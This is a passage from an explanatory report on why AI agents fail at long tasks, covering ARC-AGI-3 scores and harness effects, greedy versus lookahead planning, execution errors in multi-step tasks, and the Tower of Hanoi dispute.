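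Finally, a model could finish a level without understanding why it had succeeded. In a game called ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that this worked anyway. The win apparently confirmed the theory, and Opus didn't test other explanations. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus extended its theory into a plan to fill each target by clicking on it, and never recovered.

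The two models tended to fail in opposite ways. Opus settled on a theory quickly and stuck to it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and was more likely to mention the right one, but didn't commit to it. In one game it correctly identified a mirror effect, then moved on to theories based on Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. Agents therefore have to balance commitment against reconsideration in their beliefs about a game as well as in their plans.

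This is some of the best direct evidence for the claim that agents fail because they don't test and revise their beliefs. But ARC Prize doesn't give counts for the three errors, so it's hard to say how many failures each one caused. GPT-5.5's reasoning also came from separate runs in an "analysis mode", because the model didn't return its reasoning in the standard test.

Difficulty seeing the games properly may also have contributed. *DiG-bench* (2026), a test of discovering rules in text-based games, rewrote five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished every level of all five. The comparison isn't exact, because the public games are easier than the private ones behind the official scores and the text versions couldn't reproduce some of the spatial logic. Still, the model could work out unstated rules much better than its 0.40% score suggests.

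The Foundation argues in its paper that perception isn't the limiting factor. In one version of a public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% in the standard test and 97.1% with a harness built by outside researchers. In another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The first result shows that the model can play at least one of these games with enough help, but a harness designed for such games may also make the grid easier to interpret.

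### How fast the scores rose

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose rapidly after May. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

These scores aren't strictly comparable with the ones from March because the standard prompt has changed. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, which announced a 1.5% score for that model, mentions the change. The new prompt explicitly invited models to carry notes from one action to the next. But GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Astra all set their records after this change, so it can't explain the differences between them.

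The Decoder reports that the Foundation attributes Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, which let it explore and plan more independently. This may well be right, but it is an interpretation of the model's play, and nobody has separated the effect of reasoning from the effects of Opus 5's other differences from earlier models. Some of Astra's success with the standard harness, for instance, came with very good notes. It invented a compact notation for the positions of objects, the rules and its unfinished plans, so it had an accurate record to work from.

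Developers might also have trained their models on similar games. The Foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier versions of the benchmark. It made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones to reduce the problem, though that doesn't rule out such training.

The errors from May weren't a permanent limitation of language models. In a maze game, with a third harness and tools for running code, Astra wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. Opus 4.7 would have benefited from a similar check in ka59.

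### What the harness let the model remember

Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same private set of games. The harnesses differed in how much of its earlier work Astra could use.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that in July the standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and any brief notes it had chosen to write, but not the thinking behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

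The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses context-management features built by the model's developer. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from one action to the next. It also uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning.

The Foundation tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks:

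| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At maximum effort, changing the harness added about 36 points, nearly all that was left to gain. So context handling was the bottleneck for Astra with the standard harness on these games. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises that the Adapter with no reasoning effort beat the standard harness with maximum effort by 34 points.

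That comparison doesn't show that reasoning is unimportant, because the setting controls reasoning only in the narrow sense. A model set to "none" can still form and revise hypotheses as it plays. It may do some of this in its visible notes, which, unlike private reasoning, carry over to the next action. That could also explain why "none" unexpectedly beat "low" with the standard harness.

More thinking also helped a lot when the model couldn't keep its earlier thoughts. Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points with the standard harness but less than one with the Adapter, because the Adapter score was already close to 100%. Extra reasoning seems to have partly made up for lost context, perhaps because the model had to work out the same things again before each move.

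By contrast, better context handling wasn't enough for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that keeping its reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra, a newer model, had similar help and got almost everything right on the harder private games. The difference may be that Astra forms better hypotheses, though it may also see the grid better or make better use of a long record.

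The discarded reasoning also casts some doubt on the May analysis. A model that can't see its earlier thoughts is likely to reopen questions it has already answered, as GPT-5.5 tended to do. If the runs in that analysis also discarded its reasoning, some of its apparent indecision may have been due to missing context. This explanation fits Opus's error in ka59 less well, because Opus kept its mistaken theory from one level to the next.

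Poor execution seems to have been a smaller problem. With the Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model figures out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded.

However, the games make it unusually easy to test a hypothesis, because they are deterministic, their goals are fixed, and an agent can see at once whether it has finished a level. By contrast, an agent that misunderstands what a parent means by "an appointment this week" may complete the booking without any sign that something is wrong.

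## Does step-by-step reasoning amount to planning?

An agent can understand its goal perfectly and still take a first step that puts the goal out of reach. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* argues that this is how language-model agents usually fail at long tasks. According to the paper, an agent that reasons step by step picks whichever action looks best at that moment. This is a greedy policy, and greedy policies fail when early choices have delayed consequences.

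### A two-step example

Suppose the parent's agent can start in one of two ways. Action A is to immediately book the dentist for Thursday at three. This scores 1 now because it looks like progress, but 0 later because the appointment clashes with the school pickup. Action B is to read the inbox first. This scores 0 now, but 10 later because it leads to an appointment the parent can attend.

Suppose action A earns 1 now and 0 later, while action B earns 0 now and 10 later. A greedy agent compares only the immediate rewards and chooses A. Beam search is meant to avoid such mistakes by keeping several partial plans, ranked by their scores so far, and extending each of them. With a width of one, it keeps only the highest-scoring partial plan, so it also chooses A. An agent that uses lookahead simulates what could follow each action, compares the totals of 1 and 10, and chooses B.

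A beam of width two would keep both actions and then find the reward of 10. But suppose there is also a decoy, such as a slot at half past three that also scores 1 and also clashes with the pickup. The two bookings then fill the beam, and the search drops B before reaching its reward. A wider beam fails in the same way if there are enough decoys.

### The three propositions

The paper's three propositions generalise this example. They concern deterministic worlds, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Let $\hat u(s,a)$ be the score an agent gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, and $R$ the total reward from a run.

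Proposition 1 is that greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose that in some situation the agent prefers $a$ to $b$, so $\hat u(s,a) > \hat u(s,b)$. Then for any reward $M > 0$ and any run of at least two steps, there is a world in which

$$R_{\text{greedy}} = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \max R \ge M$$

One such world has $M$ one step after $b$ and nothing after $a$. The agent still takes $a$, because its score doesn't depend on what comes next.

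Proposition 2 is that a wider beam doesn't solve the problem. Beam search ranks partial plans by their accumulated score,

$$S_t = \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \hat u(s_i,a_i)$$

For any width $W$, there is a world in which beam search earns 0 although the best plan earns $M$. The proof gives $W+1$ decoys a score of 1 and the good action a score of 0, though $W$ decoys would fill the beam.

Proposition 3 is that in some worlds, every agent that chooses actions by $\hat u$ alone earns 0, while an agent that looks ahead by simulating one step beyond each action earns the maximum. The world built for Proposition 1 is an example, because the simulation reaches the $M$ that follows $b$.

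Lookahead has the same weakness further out, as the paper's appendix proves. Suppose an agent adds up the next $k$ rewards, counting the immediate one, in a run of $H$ steps where no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$. In the worst case it falls short of the best possible total by at least

$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor$$

Over 100 steps, an agent that looks three rewards ahead can miss 24 rewards, because each one arrives on the fourth step. How far ahead an agent needs to look depends on how long its choices take to affect its rewards, so the propositions don't divide agents neatly into those that plan and those that don't.

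### Testing the argument on knowledge graphs

To test this, the researchers wanted tasks in which only the choice of action could go wrong. They had agents answer questions using a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between people, places and things. To find where a film's director was born, for example, an agent follows one link from the film to the director and another to the birthplace. Each agent searched a part of the graph that was guaranteed to contain a path to the answer.

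The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, and changed only the method of choosing actions. Accuracy with greedy selection fell quickly as the path to the answer grew longer. Beam search helped a little, and accuracy fell more slowly with lookahead.

The researchers also set "myopic traps" at the first step. A trap is an action that ranks near the top by immediate score but makes the answer unreachable or much further away, even though a better action is available. FLARE, in the last column, is the paper's own method.

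| Measure | Greedy | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Still reached the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Greedy choice and beam search have high trap rates partly because an action counts as a trap only if its immediate score is high. The finding that a little lookahead avoided most of the traps is more informative.

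In another test, the researchers forced the agent's first action. When that action was a trap, all the methods failed, which isn't surprising because some traps cut the agent off from the answer completely. When it was correct, all the methods did about equally well, which suggests that nearly all of lookahead's advantage came from choosing the first action.

That may be because these tasks are short. Questions in the harder dataset typically need two to four links, and those in the easier one need one or two, so there isn't much left to get wrong after a correct first step. A task of 100 steps could contain many such decisions, but this experiment doesn't show how often they come up in real work.

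### How FLARE works

FLARE stands for "Future-aware Lookahead with Reward Estimation". Before each action, it does the following:

1. It simulates ahead. A language model proposes up to eight actions in each situation, and FLARE runs 16 simulations, each up to three steps deep.
2. It evaluates each simulated path as a whole, by having a language model compare it with other paths.
3. It passes the result back to every action on the path, so a good ending raises the value of the first step.
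4. It commits only to the action with the highest average value, then observes the result and plans again.

To choose which action to simulate next, FLARE picks the one with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)+1}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the action's average result so far, $N(s)$ is the number of simulations that have passed through the situation, and $N(s,a)$ is the number that tried this action there. The second term is larger for actions that FLARE has rarely tried, which stops it from settling on an early favourite. The constant $c$, set to 1.4, controls how much this matters.

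Averaged over four models and two agent frameworks, accuracy rose by 11 to 12 percentage points:

| Dataset | Greedy | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | 59.8% | 66.5% | 71.8% |
| WebQSP | 78.2% | 84.7% | 89.9% |
| GrailQA | 76.5% | 81.6% | 87.8% |

Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE beat GPT-4o with greedy choice in five of six comparisons. Plain lookahead, which simulates two steps and adds up the same kind of score the greedy agent uses, achieves about half of FLARE's average gain. The other half could come from passing values back or from better evaluation, since FLARE has a model compare whole paths.

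FLARE could also simulate the result of each action exactly, because it had the graph. Most agents have no such simulator. *The Horizon Gap* points out that when only the environment can reveal what an action does, the hard part becomes evaluating each branch efficiently and accurately. A survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), gives the example of WebDreamer, a web agent that uses a language model to predict the result of each action. Its performance got worse when it looked further ahead.

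Committing to one action at a time is cautious, but it also requires more calls to the model. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) recommends short commitments when the stakes are high and the setting is unfamiliar, and long ones when the stakes are low and the agent can predict what will happen.

### When greedy choice is good enough

The propositions assume that an action's score need not depend on its future consequences. The proof of Proposition 1 first fixes the agent's preference for $a$, then constructs a world in which $a$ leads to a bad outcome. If the score reflected each action's consequences, changing the world would have changed the score.

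Suppose the score is instead the total reward an agent can get by taking an action and then acting as well as possible. Decision theorists write this as

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the situation that follows. In the two-step example, $Q^*$ is 1 for A and 10 for B, so a greedy agent chooses B. Greedy choice is always optimal with this score.

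The score can be approximate. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, the action that looks best is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best action, so the agent loses at most $2\varepsilon H$ over $H$ steps. Such an agent can also do better than one that looks ahead. If action A gives a reward of 1 now and action B gives 100 on the fifth step, an agent that adds up the next three rewards will choose A, while an agent with accurate scores will choose B.

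So whether greedy choice is a problem depends on how well a model's scores for possible next steps reflect their long-run value. An agent that has learned to read the inbox before booking anything may do so without simulating the consequences. It would still be choosing greedily, but its scores would already reflect the later benefit of reading first.

The paper's own results suggest that training can build planning into step-by-step reasoning. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, FLARE succeeded 77.8% of the time. A model trained by reinforcement learning (rewarded for good outcomes) and allowed to think before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time without a search program. On 200 tasks, the difference is less than one task. This seems to conflict with the paper's claim that better step-by-step reasoning isn't enough for long tasks, even when it comes from reinforcement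 learning.

### Do reasoning models look ahead?

A model trained to reason can look ahead by writing "if I book Thursday and the school closes early, nobody will collect the child" before it does anything, though this only counts as lookahead if the model acts on what it wrote.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested whether models' step-by-step reasoning amounts to planning. They had 27 models play four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. Full reasoning was available for 14 of the models, mostly from 2025, and the researchers used GPT-5 to extract every move and reply those 14 had considered.

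The models looked about 1.8 moves ahead on average, counting the opponent's replies. Earlier research estimated that people look four to six moves ahead in the same game, although it inferred this from their play rather than from written reasoning. Models that considered more candidate moves won more often, but after controlling for the number of candidates, the researchers found that looking deeper made no significant difference.

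They then tried to predict each model's move from the possibilities it had written down. One formula passed values back from the deepest positions, much as FLARE does. The other, "myopic" formula scored only the position right after each candidate move. The myopic formula predicted better for all 13 models that had enough data. When the two formulas disagreed and one was right, the myopic formula was right 1,236 times and the other 512 times.

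Chen and colleagues also deleted parts of the reasoning and had three of the models choose again. With the final decision and the paragraphs about the chosen move removed, the models switched to another move in 32% to 60% of turns. Putting back only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences cut this to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Putting back the deeper lookahead as well made almost no further difference, so the models' choices depended little on it.

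This is close to the greedy policy that *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* describes, but the myopic formula does take some account of the future. It gives points for three in a row with room for a fourth, which is valuable only because of what could come next. The restored paragraphs may also have contained conclusions that the model had reached by looking further ahead. Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring distant positions could be sensible if the model's predictions of them are unreliable.

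*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), a study of models' internal activity, also finds a short planning horizon. On tasks that need several explicit steps, the researchers could predict the final answer from this activity little better than chance before the model began to reason. This shows that the model hadn't worked out the answer in advance, but it could still have planned as it wrote.

The best evidence that step-by-step reasoning can amount to planning comes from formal planning problems, which specify the starting situation, the goal and the permitted actions. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems, with one attempt at each and no tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from early 2026, solved 245. The best of three specialised planning programs solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. GPT-5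 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

Some of the models' plans had more than 200 steps. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems. It often recognised the disguised puzzle, but it never recognised four of the types, and on those it solved only seven fewer problems than with the original names. Recognising the puzzles therefore can't explain most of its success.

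A long valid plan can be written without lookahead. In block-stacking problems, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks. Someone who knows this rule can write a plan of hundreds of steps without comparing where different moves would lead.

Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, is harder to solve by rule. *PACE* (2026) explains that the player can't pull a box, so one short-sighted push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems, while the best planning program solved 22. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models consistently did worse on simplified Sokoban puzzles when the solution took more than 25 moves. Giving the models formal planning tools helped only modestly.

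Other recent models vary a lot in how well they solve planning problems without a formal planning system. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of a set of problems with or without one. GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of the four categories with the system but did much worse without it. None of these experiments includes GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models of autumn 2026. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it can handle delayed consequences in games, but the score doesn't show how far ahead it looked.

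### Is missing lookahead the bottleneck?

If agents fail mainly because they can't simulate the future, a simulator should help them a lot. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents an exact copy of their environment to try actions in. The tasks included Sokoban, navigation and handling objects with a robot arm. Most models did worse on average with the simulator, and only the GPT-5 family improved. Some models used simulation less than 1% of the time.

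The researchers trace the problem to how agents decide when to simulate, interpret the result and act on it, all of which are parts of reasoning in the broad sense. For most of these agents, the bottleneck was therefore the ability to use lookahead rather than access to it.

Telling a model to think ahead can also make its decisions worse. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested models on deferred acceptance, a matching procedure in which ranking the options honestly is the best strategy whatever happens later. Prompting the models to look one step ahead raised their error rate from 4.2% to 7.8%. GPT-4o and Gemma accounted for most of the increase, while Claude and Gemini were largely unaffected.

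These results support the bottleneck claim in the broad sense, since FLARE made the same models more accurate by letting later consequences change their early choices. But they count against the narrow claim that more chain of thought is the remedy, because a model can write about the future without acting on it. Longer reasoning still helped in four-in-a-row, where GPT-OSS-120B won more games at high reasoning effort than at medium. Chen and colleagues think such gains come mainly from considering more moves rather than looking further ahead.

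Agents with better foresight still failed in other ways. In samples of failed runs, short-sighted first choices were much rarer with FLARE than with greedy choice, but a larger share of FLARE's failures came from agents that got stuck in loops or stopped before they reached the answer.

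## Do agents still fail when they are given the right plan?

FLARE helped agents find better plans. Giving an agent a correct plan tests more directly how much planning matters. If poor planning causes most failures, most of them should then disappear.

To measure how much a correct plan helps an agent, an experiment has to compare the agent's success rates with and without one. If it measures only the success rate with the plan, it can show that good planning isn't enough, but not how much it helps.

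An agent can still make many mistakes while carrying out a detailed plan. If a parent tells it to book the dentist for Friday at four, for example, it could click on the wrong Friday.

### A task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues built a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If "chair" is 12 and "bread" is −5, the total after those two words is 7. The words given on each turn serve as the plan, and the dictionary contains all the knowledge the model needs.

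The tests used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The error rate rose as the runs went on. A constant rate would have had to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that many failures, which is hard to reconcile with an almost perfect first turn.

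The models could look up words or add pairs of numbers over long runs with almost no errors. When they received the numbers directly and only had to keep the total, accuracy declined slowly. It fell much faster when they also had to look up the numbers. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) similarly found that Qwen3 models of the same sizes kept an accurate count when each turn only added one. So these models can stay accurate over many turns if each turn is easy enough.

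A bad plan can't have caused these failures. But they are still partly failures of reasoning in the broad sense, because keeping a total up to date is a simple case of maintaining a belief.

### When a model sees its own mistakes

The error rate could rise because the text gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's history so that a chosen share of its earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. They counted an answer as right if the model had correctly updated the last total in its history, even if that total was wrong, so a planted error didn't automatically make later answers wrong.

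Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length itself lowers their accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more errors into the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. One possible reason is that language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of wrong answers makes another wrong answer more likely.

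Larger models were better at the task overall, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect on turn 100 when their history contained no errors. But planting errors in the history still made these models worse.

Evidence of how often self-conditioning affects agents on realistic tasks is only rough. The researchers read other people's notes on failed runs and estimated that something like it was involved in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of research questions), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shopping site) and 48% on ALFWorld. These estimates include cases where an agent misjudged its progress or blamed the wrong cause for a failure. Those are also failures to test and revise beliefs, so they could support the claim that reasoning is the bottleneck.

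If old mistakes cause new ones, deleting them from an agent's history may help, but it can also hide problems the agent still needs to fix. In the adding task, models did better when they could see only the most recent turns, because the last total was all they needed from the past. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the planted-error experiments had no environment in which a mistake could persist. If an agent has made a booking for the wrong Friday, deleting the mistake from its history doesn't cancel the booking, and the agent no longer knows that it should. *Feedback That Backfires* notes that clearing the context also removes the diagnosis of what went wrong.

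### What thinking repairs

Thinking before each answer got rid of self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Planted errors still made models less accurate if they were asked to work step by step but hadn't been trained to think before answering.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Reinforcement learning may have trained the thinking models to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Or the models may have benefited from no longer having their thoughts from earlier turns in the context, which let them approach each turn afresh. If the second explanation is right, part of the difference is due to how the harness manages context.

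Thinking also let models carry out far more steps at once. In another version of the task, the model received many words in a single turn and had to add up all their numbers. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, both very large models, couldn't reliably handle more than six. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3, managed more than 100. These were the longest lists that four other thinking models could add up with at least 80% accuracy:

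| Model | Words in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

A model could in principle add a list of numbers in parallel, without keeping a running total, so the researchers repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel. The models couldn't multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but got substantially further with it.

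Other uses of the extra computation helped less. Majority voting over many quick answers improved accuracy only slightly, although it worked very well when Meyerson and colleagues used it on single moves in the Towers of Hanoi. Perhaps the quick answers in the adding task tended to share mistakes. When told to recheck the total on every turn, Gemma3 models did better at first but ran out of context sooner, while the thinking Qwen3 models often made new arithmetic mistakes during the check.

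So agents can fail at execution even when the plan is correct, but execution and reasoning aren't entirely separate bottlenecks. Reasoning, in the narrow sense of thinking before each step, was a large part of what helped these models follow a correct plan for longer.

### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

A similar result had started a public argument a few months earlier. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size they could adjust. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With $N$ disks this takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

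Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with five disks nearly every time, but the models' accuracy collapsed at around eight. They failed at about the same size even when they were given the algorithm. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a basic limit on what such models can do by thinking.

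Critics objected that the tests themselves caused many of the failures. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated that a model needs about 10 tokens to write down a move, so the full solution for 13 disks would take about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 the models could produce. In someone else's repeat of the test, a model listed some moves and then wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they did very well, though there were too few trials for firm statistics.

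Lawsen also found a clear mistake in the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who can be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the models were given a zero for not solving those versions.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, argued that perfect execution is a harsh standard for long solutions. A model with a 99.99% chance of getting each move right has a 44% chance of completing the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle without an error.

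The Apple team accepted some of this. Their revised paper leaves out Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. But they point out that the solution for eight disks fits easily within the output limit, and that models typically made their first wrong move at around move 40 of 255. Models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's answers didn't prevent the collapse either.

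A small, constant chance of error on each move doesn't fit these numbers well. If every move were equally risky and half of the attempts at eight disks had gone wrong by move 40, only about 58% of attempts would get through the 31 moves needed for five disks, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved that puzzle. With 12 disks it went wrong before move 50, although it got past move 100 with 10 disks. Larger puzzles seem to have made even the early moves riskier, perhaps because the model had more disks to keep track of.

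The models may have gained nothing from the algorithm because they already knew it. To check this, the Apple team tried Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and the algorithm didn't help there either. Sinha and colleagues think the models knew what to do in the Tower of Hanoi, since the models followed the right plan for many moves before making a mistake.

Both sides can therefore agree that the models struggled to carry out a procedure, not to find one, and much of their dispute is about what to call this problem. Shojaee and colleagues call it a limit on reasoning, while Sinha and colleagues call it a failure of execution. *LEAD* (2026) takes the execution view and argues that models need to break long tasks into parts to remain stable. The million-step Hanoi solution by Meyerson and colleagues supports this remedy, since it relied on splitting the puzzle into single moves.

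The Hanoi test is also weaker evidence about agents than it seems. The model was given only an algorithm for producing the plan, so it still had to work out each move and keep track of its place, whereas the adding task supplied the next step on every turn. The model also had to write out the whole Hanoi solution without feedback, while an agent would usually find out that a move was illegal.

Khan and colleagues let o4-mini and GPT-4o run Python, as an agent can. Without tools, o4-mini had sometimes declared a solvable River Crossing puzzle with five pairs to be impossible, but both models solved it when they could run Python. On a much larger puzzle, with 20 pairs and a boat for four, GPT-4o chose a faulty strategy, used Python to carry it out and presented the invalid result. o4-mini also started with a faulty strategy, but it ran a simulation, detected the failure and switched to a strategy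 that worked.

This evidence comes from one puzzle and two models, so it shows only what can happen. Once Python handled the execution, success depended on whether the model tested and revised its plan. That is reasoning in the broad sense, and it became decisive only after the execution problem was fixed.

### How long can a model keep track without tools?

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu make the stronger claim that the design of transformers limits how long they can track an exact state. The main test, PermutationProbe, asks a model to rearrange a list of 8 to 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours. Models without tools fell below 50% accuracy once a puzzle needed a minimum of 19 to 31 swaps.

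The researchers' explanation is that each step is riskier than the last because the model has to retrieve the current order of the items every time, from a growing amount of text. A transformer draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. As the chain of thought grows, they argue, attention spreads over more text, and less of it falls on the tokens that record the current order.

In the simplest version, the chance of an error at step $d$ is

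$$e(d) = e_0 + \gamma d$$

where $e_0$ is the starting error rate and $\gamma$ is how much it grows with each step. Adding up these risks over $m$ steps gives an upper limit on the chance of making no errors:

$$P \le \exp\left(-m e_0 - \frac{\gamma m(m+1)}{2}\right)$$

The second term grows with the square of $m$, so accuracy falls faster than it would at a constant error rate. For GPT-4o, Guo and colleagues estimate $e_0 = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.001$:

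| Depth | Constant 2% error rate | Rising error rate | GPT-4o's measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 77% | 78% |
| 30 | 55% | 34% | 34% |
| 50 | 36% | 10% | under 10% at greater depths |

With the rising error rate, reliability falls to 50% at 22 steps instead of 34, and to 95% at about two. The match with the measured accuracy offers only limited support for this calculation, because the researchers chose its two numbers to fit the same data.

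The evidence for the mechanism is also incomplete. The account assumes that the error rate rises linearly, and that the model re-reads the whole state at each step instead of carrying some of it forward by another route inside the network. Guo and colleagues measured how attention spreads as the chain gets longer, but this spread accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors. The rest would have to come from attention drifting away from the key tokens, which they didn't measure. Accuracy was lower when attention was more spread out, but both change with depth, so the spread may not cause the drop in accuracy.

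The case for a built-in limit depends partly on the finding that further training raised accuracy on the deeper puzzles by only 0.9 percentage points. But the researchers trained only one model, with 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 worked solutions. A larger model or more training might produce a larger gain. Guo, Wu and Yiu write in their slides for the paper that their assessment would change if a model without tools matched the 76–94% achieved with tools beyond the 50% point.

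The comparison with tools is also unclear, because the tool in PermutationProbe is a search program that finds the whole series of swaps, so it supplies the plan as well as the record-keeping. Telling the model only how many swaps the shortest solution needed raised accuracy by 4 to 7 points. The planning is easy in principle, since any working series of swaps is acceptable and a simple sorting routine would find one. But the experiment doesn't show how many models failed because they didn't come up with such a routine.

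Other results make a general ceiling of 19 to 31 steps unlikely. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that computed an MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, by tracking an exact state through 196 tool calls, each dependent on earlier ones. However, the harness made the arithmetic reliable by sampling each small calculation several times. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote valid plans of more than 200 steps without tools, though simple rules may have made some of those plans easy to write.

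### Web agents with expert plans

Agents can go wrong in more ways on websites, but they also get feedback when they do. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) tested agents on 104 tasks on live sites, such as finding the nearest GameStop and setting it as the home store. They separately scored the high-level plan, the clicks and typing that carry it out, and replanning after a failure.

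The correct plans came from experts' notes on the milestones an agent must reach in each task. GPT-5-nano turned the notes into short plans, which the researchers corrected by hand. The plans averaged three subgoals. With these plans, GPT-5-nano completed 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 17.3%. GPT-5-nano also judged whether each task had succeeded, and it agreed with the researchers in 43 of the 50 cases they checked.

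So even with the correct plan, the best of these models, all of which are small and cheap, failed to complete nearly two thirds of the tasks. GPT-5-nano did almost as well with its own plans when it wrote them in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, but worse when it wrote them in ordinary English. Its PDDL plans left out only 2.2% of the experts' steps.

Aghzal and colleagues conclude that low-level execution is the main bottleneck. That seems right for these agents, although the researchers couldn't test how well the agents would do if their own plans were executed perfectly.

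About a third of GPT-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page. When it went directly to a web address, the address didn't work about a third of the time. In one run, it had to find deals at Great Escape, a Six Flags theme park. It tried to select the park from a menu, failed, clicked on the menu, and tried the same selection again. This failed three times.

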